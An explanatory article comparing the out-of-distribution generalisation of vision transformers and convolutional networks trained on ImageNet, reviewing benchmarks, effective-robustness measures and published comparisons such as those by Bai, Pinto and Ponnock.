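# Why vision transformers trained on ImageNet can generalise worse to other datasets than convolutional networks

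## The two kinds of network and what it means to generalise beyond ImageNet

Convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) are the two main designs of neural network for recognising what an image shows. A CNN applies the same small filters at every position in the image. A ViT splits the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. Researchers usually compare the two on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They count how many of 50,000 separate validation photographs each network labels correctly.

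Two networks with the same ImageNet accuracy can still differ by several points on other images. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compares the CNN ConvNeXt-B with a ViT-B/16. Both label 85.5% of the ImageNet validation photographs correctly, and they have almost the same number of weights (89 and 87 million). On a benchmark of 19 other image tasks, with the networks frozen and only a simple classifier trained on top, the CNN averaged 71.0% and the ViT 67.8%. But on altered versions of ImageNet, the two scored about the same on average. Versions of the two architectures trained on captioned web images also scored the same on the 19 tasks, both averaging 72.2%.

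The transformer does better in other comparisons. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ViT, compared a large ViT with a very large CNN, both pretrained on the same 300 million images. The ViT scored 0.2 points higher on ImageNet and 0.7 points higher on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

ViTs trained on ImageNet generalise worse than convolutional networks only for some tests, training data and training recipes (the optimiser, schedule, augmentation and regularisation), and which ones is an empirical question. The proposed causes range from missing built-in assumptions about images to the sharpness of the solution that training finds (how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly).

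### From pixels to a class

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), is a good example of a CNN. It takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels. The first layer has 64 filters, each a 7×7 grid of weights. A filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its weights, adds up the products and writes the sum into a map. Then it moves two pixels along (a stride of 2) and repeats this with the same weights. This gives 64 maps of 112×112 values. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window, also with a stride of 2, which shrinks the maps to 56×56.

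Four stages of further filters follow, mostly 1×1 and 3×3. Across these stages the maps shrink from 56×56 to 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7, while their number grows from 256 to 2,048. Every few layers a shortcut adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes y = F(x) + x and the filters only have to learn the change F. He and colleagues added the shortcuts because deeper networks trained badly without them. A plain 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.5%, compared with 27.9% for a plain 18-layer one. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error rate fell to 25.0%.

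At the end, global average pooling replaces each 7×7 map with its mean. The 2,048 means are the network's features. A linear layer converts them into 1,000 scores, one per class, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

A ViT-B/16 starts from the same 224×224 image but cuts it into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16×16 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch is a list of 768 numbers. The steps are then:

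1. A linear layer maps each patch to a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding.
2. The network puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front of the 196 patch vectors.
3. It adds a learned position code to each vector. Without these codes the later layers could not tell where in the picture a patch came from.
4. The 197 vectors pass through 12 identical blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a small two-layer network (MLP).
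5. A linear layer reads the class from the final state of the class token and ignores the patch vectors.

Self-attention is the step that moves information between patches. From each vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares every query with every key by an inner product, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and gives each position the weighted sum of all the values:

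Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Here d is the length of a key, which is 64 in ViT-B/16. Each layer of that model runs 12 attention heads in parallel. The MLP then processes each vector separately, expanding it from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reducing it back to 768. Both the attention and the MLP have shortcut connections like those in ResNet.

The practical difference between the two networks is how much of the image a single layer can draw on. Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, point out that a CNN has to stack many layers before it can combine information from distant parts of an image, whereas self-attention relates all patches to one another from the first layer on. Cutting the image into patches is a less important difference, since it is itself a convolution with large filters that do not overlap. When Liu,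 Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, gave a ResNet-style network a first layer of this kind, with 4×4 patches, its ImageNet accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.5%.

### The networks that recur

Most of the older comparisons use a ResNet as the CNN. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) introduced a family of ResNets built for reuse on other datasets. The default BiT model has 152 layers, each four times the usual width, and 928 million weights. It omits batch normalisation, a standard way of stabilising training, because Kolesnikov and colleagues found that the technique harmed transfer.

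Liu and colleagues built ConvNeXt by modifying a ResNet step by step to resemble a transformer, using 7×7 filters and fewer activation and normalisation layers but no attention. Before changing the architecture, they trained ResNet-50 with a recipe close to those used for transformers, with stronger augmentation and 300 passes through the data instead of the original 90. This raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. When a ViT beats a ResNet, part of the lead may therefore come from the training recipe. Vishniakov and colleagues chose ConvNeXt over ResNet partly for this reason.

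DeiT and DeiT III are ViTs trained with new recipes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K alone were a few points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, but more accurate when trained on much more data. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeiT, which uses the ViT-B architecture and reaches 81.8% accuracy with no images beyond ImageNet-1K. A distilled variant, which also learns to reproduce the labels that a trained CNN assigns, reaches about 83%. Touvron and colleagues suspect that distillation passes some of the CNN's inductive bias to the transformer, which would make this variant poorly suited to comparing the two designs.

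The third recipe is from *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022). It replaces automatically tuned augmentation with a random choice among greyscale, solarisation (which distorts the colours strongly) and blur, and it changes the loss function and the cropping. A ViT-B trained this way on ImageNet-1K reaches 83.1%. The ViT that did worse than ConvNeXt on the 19 tasks is also a DeiT III model, but was pretrained on more data. The name "ViT-B/16" therefore covers networks with essentially the same architecture but ImageNet scores of 81.8%, 83.1% and 85.5%.

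### What "trained on ImageNet" can mean

"Trained on ImageNet" can mean trained only on ImageNet-1K, or trained first on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet-1K. Both supervised networks in the comparison by Vishniakov and colleagues were trained the second way. The choice of pretraining data makes a large difference for CNNs too. Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained the same BiT network on each collection and fine-tuned it on several datasets. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet-1K raised accuracy by 4.1 points on ImageNet-1K itself, 6.0 on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 everyday classes) and 9.4 on a dataset of flower species.

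The 300 million images that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used come from JFT-300M, an in-house Google dataset with about 18,000 classes, where roughly a fifth of the labels are wrong. CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), learns from 400 million images paired with text instead of class labels. Its image network and text network are trained together to give matching pairs similar vectors. CLIP can then classify an image "zero-shot" by comparing it with a written description of each class and picking the closest. The paper reports that zero-shot CLIP models are much more robust than supervised ImageNet models of the same accuracy.

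The image network inside a CLIP model can be a CNN or a ViT, so CLIP models can also be used to compare the two architectures. Vishniakov and colleagues tested one of each, both trained on LAION-400M, a public set of captioned web images. ConvNeXt reached 66.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and the ViT reached 67.0%. These scores were far below those of the supervised pair, though the CLIP models did better on the 19 tasks.

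### Same classes, different images

Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically. Out-of-distribution tests of ImageNet networks come in two forms. A same-class shift keeps the ImageNet labels and changes the images, so researchers can test the network unchanged. New-class transfer uses a dataset with other labels, so researchers have to replace the network's last layer and train the new one. A same-class test therefore measures the whole network, including its ImageNet classifier, while new-class transfer measures the features that the classifier uses. Doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. For example, features that keep only what separates the 1,000 ImageNet classes might be enough to recognise a sketch of a lighthouse but useless for counting the objects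 in a scene.

Five same-class tests appear in most comparisons. The sizes of ImageNet-R, -Sketch and -A below follow *Effortless Active Labeling for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2025).

| Test | Images | Classes | Change from ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | New photographs, collected by the original procedure |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and other renditions |
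| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Sketches |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong |
| ImageNet-C | 50,000 per corruption and severity | 1,000 | Validation photographs with added noise, blur, weather or digital damage |

ImageNet-V2 is the mildest change from ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating, as closely as they could, the process that produced the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models, but their ranking hardly changed. Plotted against the original accuracy, the new accuracy followed a straight line, about 1.11 times the original score minus 20.2 points, so a network with 80% on ImageNet should get about 69% on V2. Later comparisons can use this kind of line as a baseline and look for networks that land above or below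 it. The models used to fit this line predate the ViT.

ImageNet-R is much harder. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built it from renditions, meaning images other than photographs, which ImageNet's collectors had been told to leave out. A ResNet-50 that misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in the 200 classes misclassifies 63.9% of the renditions. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K barely helped (62.8%). Pretraining on a billion Instagram images could help, but Instagram contains many drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R is no longer clearly out-of-distribution for such a network. The same caution applies to any network trained on web images, including CLIP. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced a related test, ImageNet-Sketch, in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They wanted CNNs to rely less on texture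 and more on the overall structure of an image, and sketches have little of the usual texture.

Comparisons of CNNs and ViTs on ImageNet-A need some care because its images were selected against one particular CNN. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that the dataset's makers downloaded images of ImageNet classes and deleted every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, along with those where it gave the right class more than 15% confidence. The remaining images also fool other models, but the selection accounts for part of any lead a ViT has over a ResNet-50 on them.

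In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made ImageNet-C by artificially corrupting the ImageNet validation photographs. *RobustART* (2021) describes the dataset as having 15 types of corruption, each at five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that ResNets were far more accurate than AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but had almost the same relative robustness, meaning that corruption reduced their performance by about the same proportion.

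### New classes: VTAB, linear probes and fine-tuning

The 19 tasks on which ConvNeXt beat the ViT make up the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), introduced in *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (Zhai, Puigcerver and colleagues, 2019). Seven tasks are "natural" and use ordinary photographs, such as pets, flowers, textures and house numbers. Four are "specialised" and use satellite or medical images. The other eight are "structured", such as counting objects in a rendered scene or judging the distance to the nearest car. Zhai and colleagues framed every task as classification, so a network judges distance by choosing among ranges. In the standard version, a network gets 1,000 labelled examples per task, and its score is the average of its 19 accuracies. The structured tasks, which look least like ImageNet, therefore carry the most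 weight as a group.

Researchers usually adapt a network to a new task in one of two ways. For a linear probe, they freeze all the weights and train a linear classifier on the features the network outputs for each image (2,048 numbers for ResNet-50, 768 for ViT-B/16). For fine-tuning, they replace the last layer and continue training the whole network. The score in both cases is accuracy on the new dataset's test images.

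The choice between linear probes and fine-tuning can change a network's score considerably. Zhai and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K both ways, and it averaged 57.3% with linear probes and 65.6% with fine-tuning. The two methods can also rank networks differently, especially on the specialised and structured tasks. A network trained as part of an image generator beat two self-supervised networks on linear probes but lost clearly to both after fine-tuning. A probe can only use information that a linear classifier can extract from the features. If the features hold information in a more complex form, fine-tuning may recover it, but the probe will underestimate the network. ConvNeXt's 3.2-point lead over the ViT was measured with linear probes, so it may differ after fine-tuning.

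Fine-tuning has its own weakness, because the result depends on how thoroughly one searches for good settings. In the 65.6% run, Zhai and colleagues tried only two learning rates and two schedules per task. The same ResNet-50 reached 71.2% with a large random search over optimisers, schedules, image sizes and other settings. That 5.6-point gain is bigger than the gap between ConvNeXt and the ViT, so a fine-tuning comparison is fair only if both networks get the same search.

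## Accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet

Tests that keep ImageNet's classes leave the network unchanged, which should make it easier to compare a CNN with a ViT. Published comparisons still disagree. Much of the disagreement arises because the networks differ in more than architecture. One may also have higher accuracy on the original ImageNet, more pretraining data, or a newer training recipe.

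### Effective robustness

Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better on altered versions of it too. If a ViT beats a CNN on ImageNet-R and also on ImageNet, its lead on ImageNet-R might only mean that it is the better classifier overall. Effective robustness takes this into account. It is a network's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy one would expect from its ID accuracy:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy)

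The function β is a trend fitted to the scores of many networks. For ImageNet-V2, β can be the line that Recht and colleagues found (1.11 times the ImageNet accuracy, minus 20.2 points). Suppose a CNN scores 80% on ImageNet and 69% on V2, while a ViT scores 84% and 72%. The line predicts V2 scores of 68.6% for the CNN and 73.0% for the ViT, so the CNN's effective robustness is +0.4 points and the ViT's is −1.0. The ViT's 3-point lead on V2 is smaller than the 4.4 points the line predicts, but the ViT is still the better choice for someone who only wants to label the V2 photographs.

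Some studies use a simpler measure, either the difference between ID and OOD accuracy or the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy. Both can favour the more accurate network. For example, two networks exactly on the V2 line, with ID accuracies of 80% and 84%, lose 11.4 and 11.0 points and keep 85.8% and 87.0% of their accuracy. The second looks more robust on both measures, although both have exactly the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) calls the ratio "effective robustness" and notes that Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) defined the term as the distance from a fitted trend.

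Comparisons between networks with equal ImageNet accuracy are the most informative, because all these measures then rank the networks the same way and nobody has to fit β.

### The early studies

ViTs did better in most of the first comparisons, from 2021 and 2022. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) compared ViTs with BiT models. Both were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. But the ViTs were trained with the Adam optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training, while the BiT models were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and no dropout.

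On ImageNet-A, ViT-L/16 (the large ViT) scored 28.1%. Paul and Chen put this at 4.3 times the score of BiT-R101x3, a ResNet with 101 layers of three times the usual width, which must therefore have scored about 6.5%. The published ImageNet accuracies of the two networks are 85.2% and 84.7%, so ID accuracy could not explain such a lead. The ViT also did better on ImageNet-C, with a mean corruption error of 45.5 against 58.3. (This is the error rate averaged over the corruptions and scaled by AlexNet's, so lower is better.)

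Paul and Chen attributed much of vision transformers' robustness to attention, but some of their evidence for this is weak. Among networks trained only on ImageNet-1K, a small ViT scored 6.4% on ImageNet-A and 26.1% on ImageNet-R, while a smaller CNN with an added attention-like block scored 7.4% and 32.7%. As Paul and Chen acknowledge, the training recipes differed, so these scores can't be attributed to either attention or convolution.

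*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compares ViTs and BiT-style ResNets with different pretraining data. The models came from the teams that had developed them, and each was pretrained on ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K or JFT-300M and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The table gives the accuracies of ViT-L/16 (307 million weights) and ResNet-101x3 (401 million), which has the same architecture as BiT-R101x3.

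| Pretraining data | Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-L/16 | 76.5% | 49.3% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-101x3 | 80.3% | 53.4% | 24.5% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | ViT-L/16 | 85.1% | 70.0% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet-21K | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5% | 63.1% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 76.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |
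| JFT-300M | ResNet-101x3 | 86.3% | 69.2% | 62.6% | 40.2% |

The CNN scores higher in every column when the models are trained on ImageNet-1K alone, and the ViT scores higher in every column when they are trained on more data. Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that ViTs are less robust than ResNets of similar size when pretrained on little data, but at least as robust when pretrained on a lot.

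However, the ImageNet-1K rows partly reflect the ViT's low ImageNet accuracy. In the same study, two other pairs trained only on ImageNet-1K had almost equal ImageNet accuracy. In the first pair, ViT-B/16 scored 77.9% and ResNet-101x1 (the normal width) 78.0%. The ViT was 2.0 points better on ImageNet-C (corruptions) and 0.7 better on ImageNet-A, but 1.1 worse on ImageNet-R (renditions). In the second, ViT-L/16 scored 76.5% and ResNet-50x1 76.8%. The ViT was 3.2 points better on ImageNet-C and 2.5 better on ImageNet-A, but 3.6 worse on ImageNet-R. The ViT was worse only on ImageNet-R in both pairs, though two pairs are not many.

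Vision transformers' lead over convolutional networks on corrupted images depends on how the models are trained. Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pretraining or Strong Data Augmentations*, found that a ViT-B/16 trained with light augmentation reached 46.6% accuracy on ImageNet-C, compared with 50.0% for a ResNet-152.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts*, sorted the tests by what changes in the image:

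- Background shifts put the object in front of a different background (ImageNet-9).
- Corruption shifts add noise, blur and the like (ImageNet-C).
- Texture shifts replace the surface texture and keep the shape (Stylized-ImageNet and a set of "cue conflict" images).
- Style shifts change several things at once, as a painting or cartoon does (ImageNet-R and DomainNet).

Zhang and colleagues compared DeiT models with a ResNet-50-sized BiT, all trained only on ImageNet. They also trained a second BiT with DeiT's augmentation to control for that part of the training recipe. ViTs with no more weights than the CNN were over 5 points more accurate under most types of shift. However, DeiT-S (the small DeiT) also beat both BiT versions on ImageNet itself. The ViTs also had a smaller drop from in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy, but this drop tends to shrink as a network gets more accurate.

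In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer and colleagues (2021) tested models on images with parts missing. Some ViTs kept about 60% accuracy on ImageNet after a random 80% of each image was removed, far more than the CNNs did. They also found that the ViTs depended less on texture. However, random occlusion is a special kind of shift, and DeiT-type training recipes include augmentations that cut out or replace parts of images.

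### One recipe for both networks

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that the earlier studies had compared networks that differed in size and training. They trained a transformer, DeiT-S (about 22 million weights), and a convolutional network, ResNet-50 (about 25 million), on ImageNet-1K for 100 epochs (passes through the data). On unaltered ImageNet images, DeiT-S reached 76.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

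Bai and colleagues first tested adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy on images that an attacker has changed slightly to fool the network. Under a very weak attack, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. Under an attack of the usual strength, both fell to zero, so Bai and colleagues retrained both networks on attacked images. DeiT-S then reached 35.5% and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. But the ResNet used the activation function ReLU, which has a kink at zero, while DeiT used GELU, which is smooth. With GELU, the ResNet also reached 35.5%.

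The training recipe had a similar effect when the attacker pasted small textured patches into the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. DeiT-S had trained with three augmentations that the ResNet lacked: RandAugment, which applies random edits, Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Training the ResNet with RandAugment and CutMix raised its score to 52.4%. So a CNN could match the transformer under both kinds of attack.

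On ImageNet-A, an out-of-distribution test, DeiT-S scored 9.0 points higher than the ResNet when both were trained with their usual recipes. Giving the ResNet DeiT's full recipe raised its score by only 1.3 points. Bai and colleagues suspected that this recipe regularised the ResNet too strongly, so they changed one part at a time. A smoother learning-rate schedule helped slightly, while DeiT's optimiser, AdamW, made every score a little worse. The best combination, SGD with the smoother schedule, RandAugment and Mixup, doubled the ResNet's original ImageNet-A score to 6.3%, about half of DeiT-S's.

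| Network | Epochs | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, usual CNN recipe | 100 | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeiT recipe | 100 | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 100 | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | 100 | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 300 | 78.1% | 8.8% | 50.3 | 9.5% |
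| ResNet-101 | 300 | 80.2% | 17.6% | 45.8 | 11.9% |
| DeiT-S | 300 | 79.9% | 19.2% | 42.8 | 15.1% |
| ResNet-200 | 300 | 82.1% | 23.8% | 40.8 | 13.6% |
| DeiT-B | 300 | 81.8% | 27.9% | 38.0 | 17.9% |

Bai and colleagues ran two further experiments to find the source of the transformer's remaining lead. In the first, they trained a ResNet-50 to reproduce DeiT-S's output probabilities, and it reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A. A DeiT-S trained the same way on a ResNet-50's outputs reached 10.9%, far above its teacher. In the second, they built a hybrid by feeding the output of a ResNet-18 into a small DeiT. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and by 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet, but scored below the pure transformer. They concluded that the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture is the main reason for its stronger out-of-distribution results.

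ImageNet-A puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage by design. The 300-epoch runs avoid this by adding larger ResNets, and they show that DeiT-S's lead depends heavily on which ResNet it is compared with. DeiT-S is 10.4 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, but it is also 1.8 points more accurate on ImageNet. Its lead on ImageNet-A is 1.6 points over ResNet-101, which is 0.3 points more accurate than DeiT-S on ImageNet.

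One can estimate effective robustness from these runs by using straight lines between the three ResNets' scores as β. At DeiT-S's ImageNet accuracy, the line predicts about 16.3% on ImageNet-A, so DeiT-S has an effective robustness of about 2.9 points, and DeiT-B has one of about 5.1 points. On Stylized-ImageNet, their effective robustness is about 3.5 and 4.6 points, and on ImageNet-C both have errors about 3.6 lower than the ResNets' line predicts. The DeiTs therefore still lead with a shared training recipe and a correction for ID accuracy, but on ImageNet-A, DeiT-S's corrected lead is less than a third of its raw lead over ResNet-50. DeiT-S also has about half as many weights as ResNet-101.

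### Newer CNNs

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, thought this kind of control was the wrong way to compare the architectures. Cutting DeiT's training to 100 epochs and dropping some of its regularisation makes it comparable to a ResNet, but also makes it a worse network than anyone would use. They preferred to compare each architecture at its best, so they downloaded trained networks from timm, a widely used library of image models, with their original training recipes.

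The CNNs were BiT and ConvNeXt, and the transformers were ViT and Swin. In Swin, unlike in a plain ViT, each patch exchanges information only with patches in the same local window. The windows shift between layers, and the grid of patches gets coarser with depth, as the feature maps in a CNN do. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

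| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.2% | 67.1% | 47.6% | 35.1% | 30.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.5% | 75.4% | 62.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 86.3% | 76.8% | 64.6% | 50.1% | 58.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 66.3% | 43.2% | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 74.3% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 47.1% |
| Swin-B | 84.7% | 74.7% | 59.6% | 45.1% | 49.7% |
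| Swin-L | 85.8% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 48.9% | 59.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1K only | 83.7% | 73.7% | 51.7% | 38.3% | 35.8% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1K only | 83.1% | 72.1% | 47.2% | 32.6% | 34.4% |

ConvNeXt-B, a CNN, does better on all four out-of-distribution tests than Swin-B, a transformer with almost the same number of weights. ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are also about equal in size. ConvNeXt-L does better on three of the tests, and Swin-L does better on ImageNet-A by 1.3 points. Pinto and colleagues found that neither CNNs nor transformers were clearly better.

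Their plain ViT-B/16 did much worse than ConvNeXt-B, but this result should carry little weight because the model reached only 78.0% on ImageNet. The ViT-B/16 that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested reached 84.0% with the same pretraining data. Vishniakov and colleagues made a fairer comparison between two networks matched on ImageNet accuracy, and found them about equally robust on average.

The last two rows come closest to the case of a transformer trained on ImageNet alone. ConvNeXt-B leads Swin-B by 4.5 points on ImageNet-R and by more than 5 on ImageNet-Sketch, although their ImageNet scores are less than a point apart. Part of this lead is still due to the difference in their ImageNet accuracy. Pinto and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt-L trained the same way, and it scored only 0.4 points higher than ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet but 2.2 points higher on ImageNet-R. They declined to draw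 conclusions from so few networks, and Swin is not a plain ViT.

### How the test images are prepared

The way test images are prepared can affect accuracy more than the choice of architecture. For their main results, Pinto and colleagues shrank every image to 256×256 pixels and cropped it to the central 224×224. When they switched to the settings that the timm library recommends for each model, the ViT, ConvNeXt and Swin scores barely changed, but BiT-R152x4 rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on ImageNet and from 30.8% to 58.5% on ImageNet-A. Even the smallest BiT, with 25 million weights, then scored 26.9% on ImageNet-A, compared with 23.3% for ViT-B/16. ImageNet-A is made up of images that a ResNet misclassified, so one would have expected BiT, which is also a ResNet, to score lower than ViT.

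This casts doubt on Paul and Chen's large ImageNet-A lead. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured 28.1% for ViT-L/16 with ImageNet-21K pretraining, but they measured 25.0% for the CNN that scored about 6.5% in Paul and Chen's tests. Pinto and colleagues got 27.1% for that CNN with the standard crop and 53.1% with the recommended settings. Paul and Chen may have had a preprocessing problem. When they tested the effect of masking parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their BiT-R101x3 scored 79% with nothing masked, well below its published 84.7%. Pinto and colleagues saw about the same shortfall with the standard crop. The standard crop alone would not lower the ImageNet-A score to 6.5%, so some of the discrepancy remains unexplained, but 6.5% is not a good estimate of this CNN's accuracy.

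### Does self-attention deserve the credit?

Bai and colleagues attributed the transformers' lead to self-attention, but Pinto and colleagues doubted this explanation. Both sets of measurements can be right. Bai and colleagues kept the training recipe constant and replaced a ResNet with a DeiT, which differs in more than attention. It also cuts the image into patches, uses GELU, and has different normalisation and far fewer activation layers. Their experiment is good evidence that something in the architecture helps, but it doesn't show whether that something is attention. The hybrid doesn't show this either, because its transformer blocks had all of these features too.

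ConvNeXt shares many design features with the transformers but doesn't use attention, and it performs about as well. Pinto and colleagues therefore suggested that these shared features might account for much of the improvement over older CNNs. They called this speculation because their networks also differed in their training recipes.

They also tested whether attention keeps a network from relying on shortcuts. They joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, so that a 0 always came with a car and a 1 always with a truck, and fine-tuned each network to tell the two combinations apart. Either half was enough to do this. When they replaced the photographs at random, accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 100%. When they replaced the digits instead, it fell to between 48% and 53%, about chance. All of the networks had learned the digit and more or less ignored the photograph, though ViT-L/16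 was a slight exception.

The results on backgrounds were similar. ImageNet-9 includes images in which the object is pasted onto a background from its own class or from a random class. Accuracy was lower on the random backgrounds by 3.5 points for ConvNeXt-B, 4.3 for ViT-B/16, 4.5 for Swin-B and between 4.5 and 7.0 for the BiT models. Zhang and colleagues had found that ViTs depend less on backgrounds than a small BiT does and attributed this to the architecture, but ConvNeXt depends on them even less. In Pinto and colleagues' texture test, ViT-L/16 was clearly the best network, ViT-B/16 was level with ConvNeXt-B, and Swin-B was worse than both.

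*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai, Zhou and Xie, 2022) tested more directly whether attention is needed. Bai and Xie had also worked on the earlier study that credited self-attention. The new study added transformer design choices to a CNN by cutting the input into patches, using larger filters, and removing some of the activation and normalisation layers. The resulting networks had no attention and were at least as robust as transformers on OOD tests. This is strong evidence that a CNN does not need attention to close the gap that Bai and colleagues had measured.

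The architecture may also matter less than these comparisons suggest. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel et al., 2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine architectures and tested them on 172 pairs of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. ID accuracy was the best single predictor of OOD accuracy, better than measures such as calibration or adversarial robustness. The strength of this relation varied a lot between datasets, so a β fitted on one test may be useless on another. Without other information, the network with the higher ID accuracy is still the sensible choice.

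### Changing the attention itself

In August 2026 Ponnock published an experiment that altered the structure of a ViT's attention and tested whether its robustness changed. The experiment builds on work by Li and colleagues (2024), who trained new ViTs to copy the attention maps of a pretrained one, which show which patches draw information from which others. The new ViTs came close to a fine-tuned network in ID accuracy but did worse on shifted data.

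Ponnock worked with a small ViT and ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of the ImageNet classes. The teacher was a ViT that had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. Ponnock trained three kinds of student, with three random seeds each:

1. The first kind started from random weights and learned only from the labels.
2. The second kind started from the teacher's weights and fine-tuned them.
3. The third kind started from random weights and learned from the labels, with an extra penalty whenever its attention differed from the teacher's in any layer or head.

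The robustness score was the ratio of OOD to ID accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, -R, -Sketch and -V2.

The copies reproduced the teacher's attention almost perfectly. Their attention was about 97 times closer to the teacher's than the fine-tuned students' was, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). But the copies were less robust, with ratios 0.058, 0.032 and 0.018 lower than those of the fine-tuned students with the same seeds.

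Most of this gap came from stopping training too early. Ponnock had used a rule that ended a run when its ID accuracy stopped improving, and the three copies had stopped after 145, 220 and 290 of 300 epochs. When Ponnock repeated the runs without the rule, the gaps shrank to 0.004, 0.001 and 0.011. The attention hardly changed with the longer training, so the improvement must have come from something else in the network. This is a reason to be careful with older comparisons that used short training schedules, such as the 100 epochs that Bai and colleagues used for most of their tests.

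Ponnock then trained the third kind of student with a second penalty that pushed different patches to attend to different places. The strongest penalty changed the overlap between patches' attention by 0.025, a little over half the difference between the copies and the fine-tuned students. Ponnock had predicted that this would make the copies more robust, but at equal ID accuracy the average ratio showed no trend as the penalty grew, changing by −0.3, +0.8, +0.2 and 0.0 percentage points.

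This null result is fairly weak because each setting had only three seeds. The 95% intervals around these averages range from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points, so an effect of a few points could have gone unnoticed, and the DeiT models led the ResNets by only a few points.

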